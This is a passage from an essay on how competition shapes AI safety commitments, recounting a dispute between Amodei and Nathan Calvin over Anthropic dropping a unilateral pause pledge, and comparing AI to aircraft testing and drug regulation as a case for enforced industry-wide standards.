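A company that pauses between steps may fall behind one that doesn't. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts a dispute over this between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI safety. Calvin criticised Anthropic for dropping its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei argued that the change was necessary for flexibility, and that Anthropic does far more to raise safety standards across the industry when it is at the frontier.

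This argument has some merit, since rivals are more likely to copy a successful company. But it would justify taking the next step at almost any level of danger, as long as a competitor was close behind.

Competition affects aircraft and drug development too. The Air Force was racing the Navy when Yeager lost control of the X-1A, and a drug company loses part of its patent term while it runs trials. But a drug company can't overtake a careful rival by skipping the trials, because regulators won't let it sell the drug. Christiano supported voluntary AI policies in 2023 partly because he thought they made effective regulation more likely. Cotra argues that the industry will probably need shared technical standards, enforced on every company and across borders.

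In 1938, the United States began requiring evidence that a drug was safe before it could be sold. The year before, a medicine made with a poisonous solvent had killed more than 100 people. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, lawmakers would have to write rules for AI in response to the much smaller incidents that have already happened, because they could not write them after the disaster that proved the need for them.
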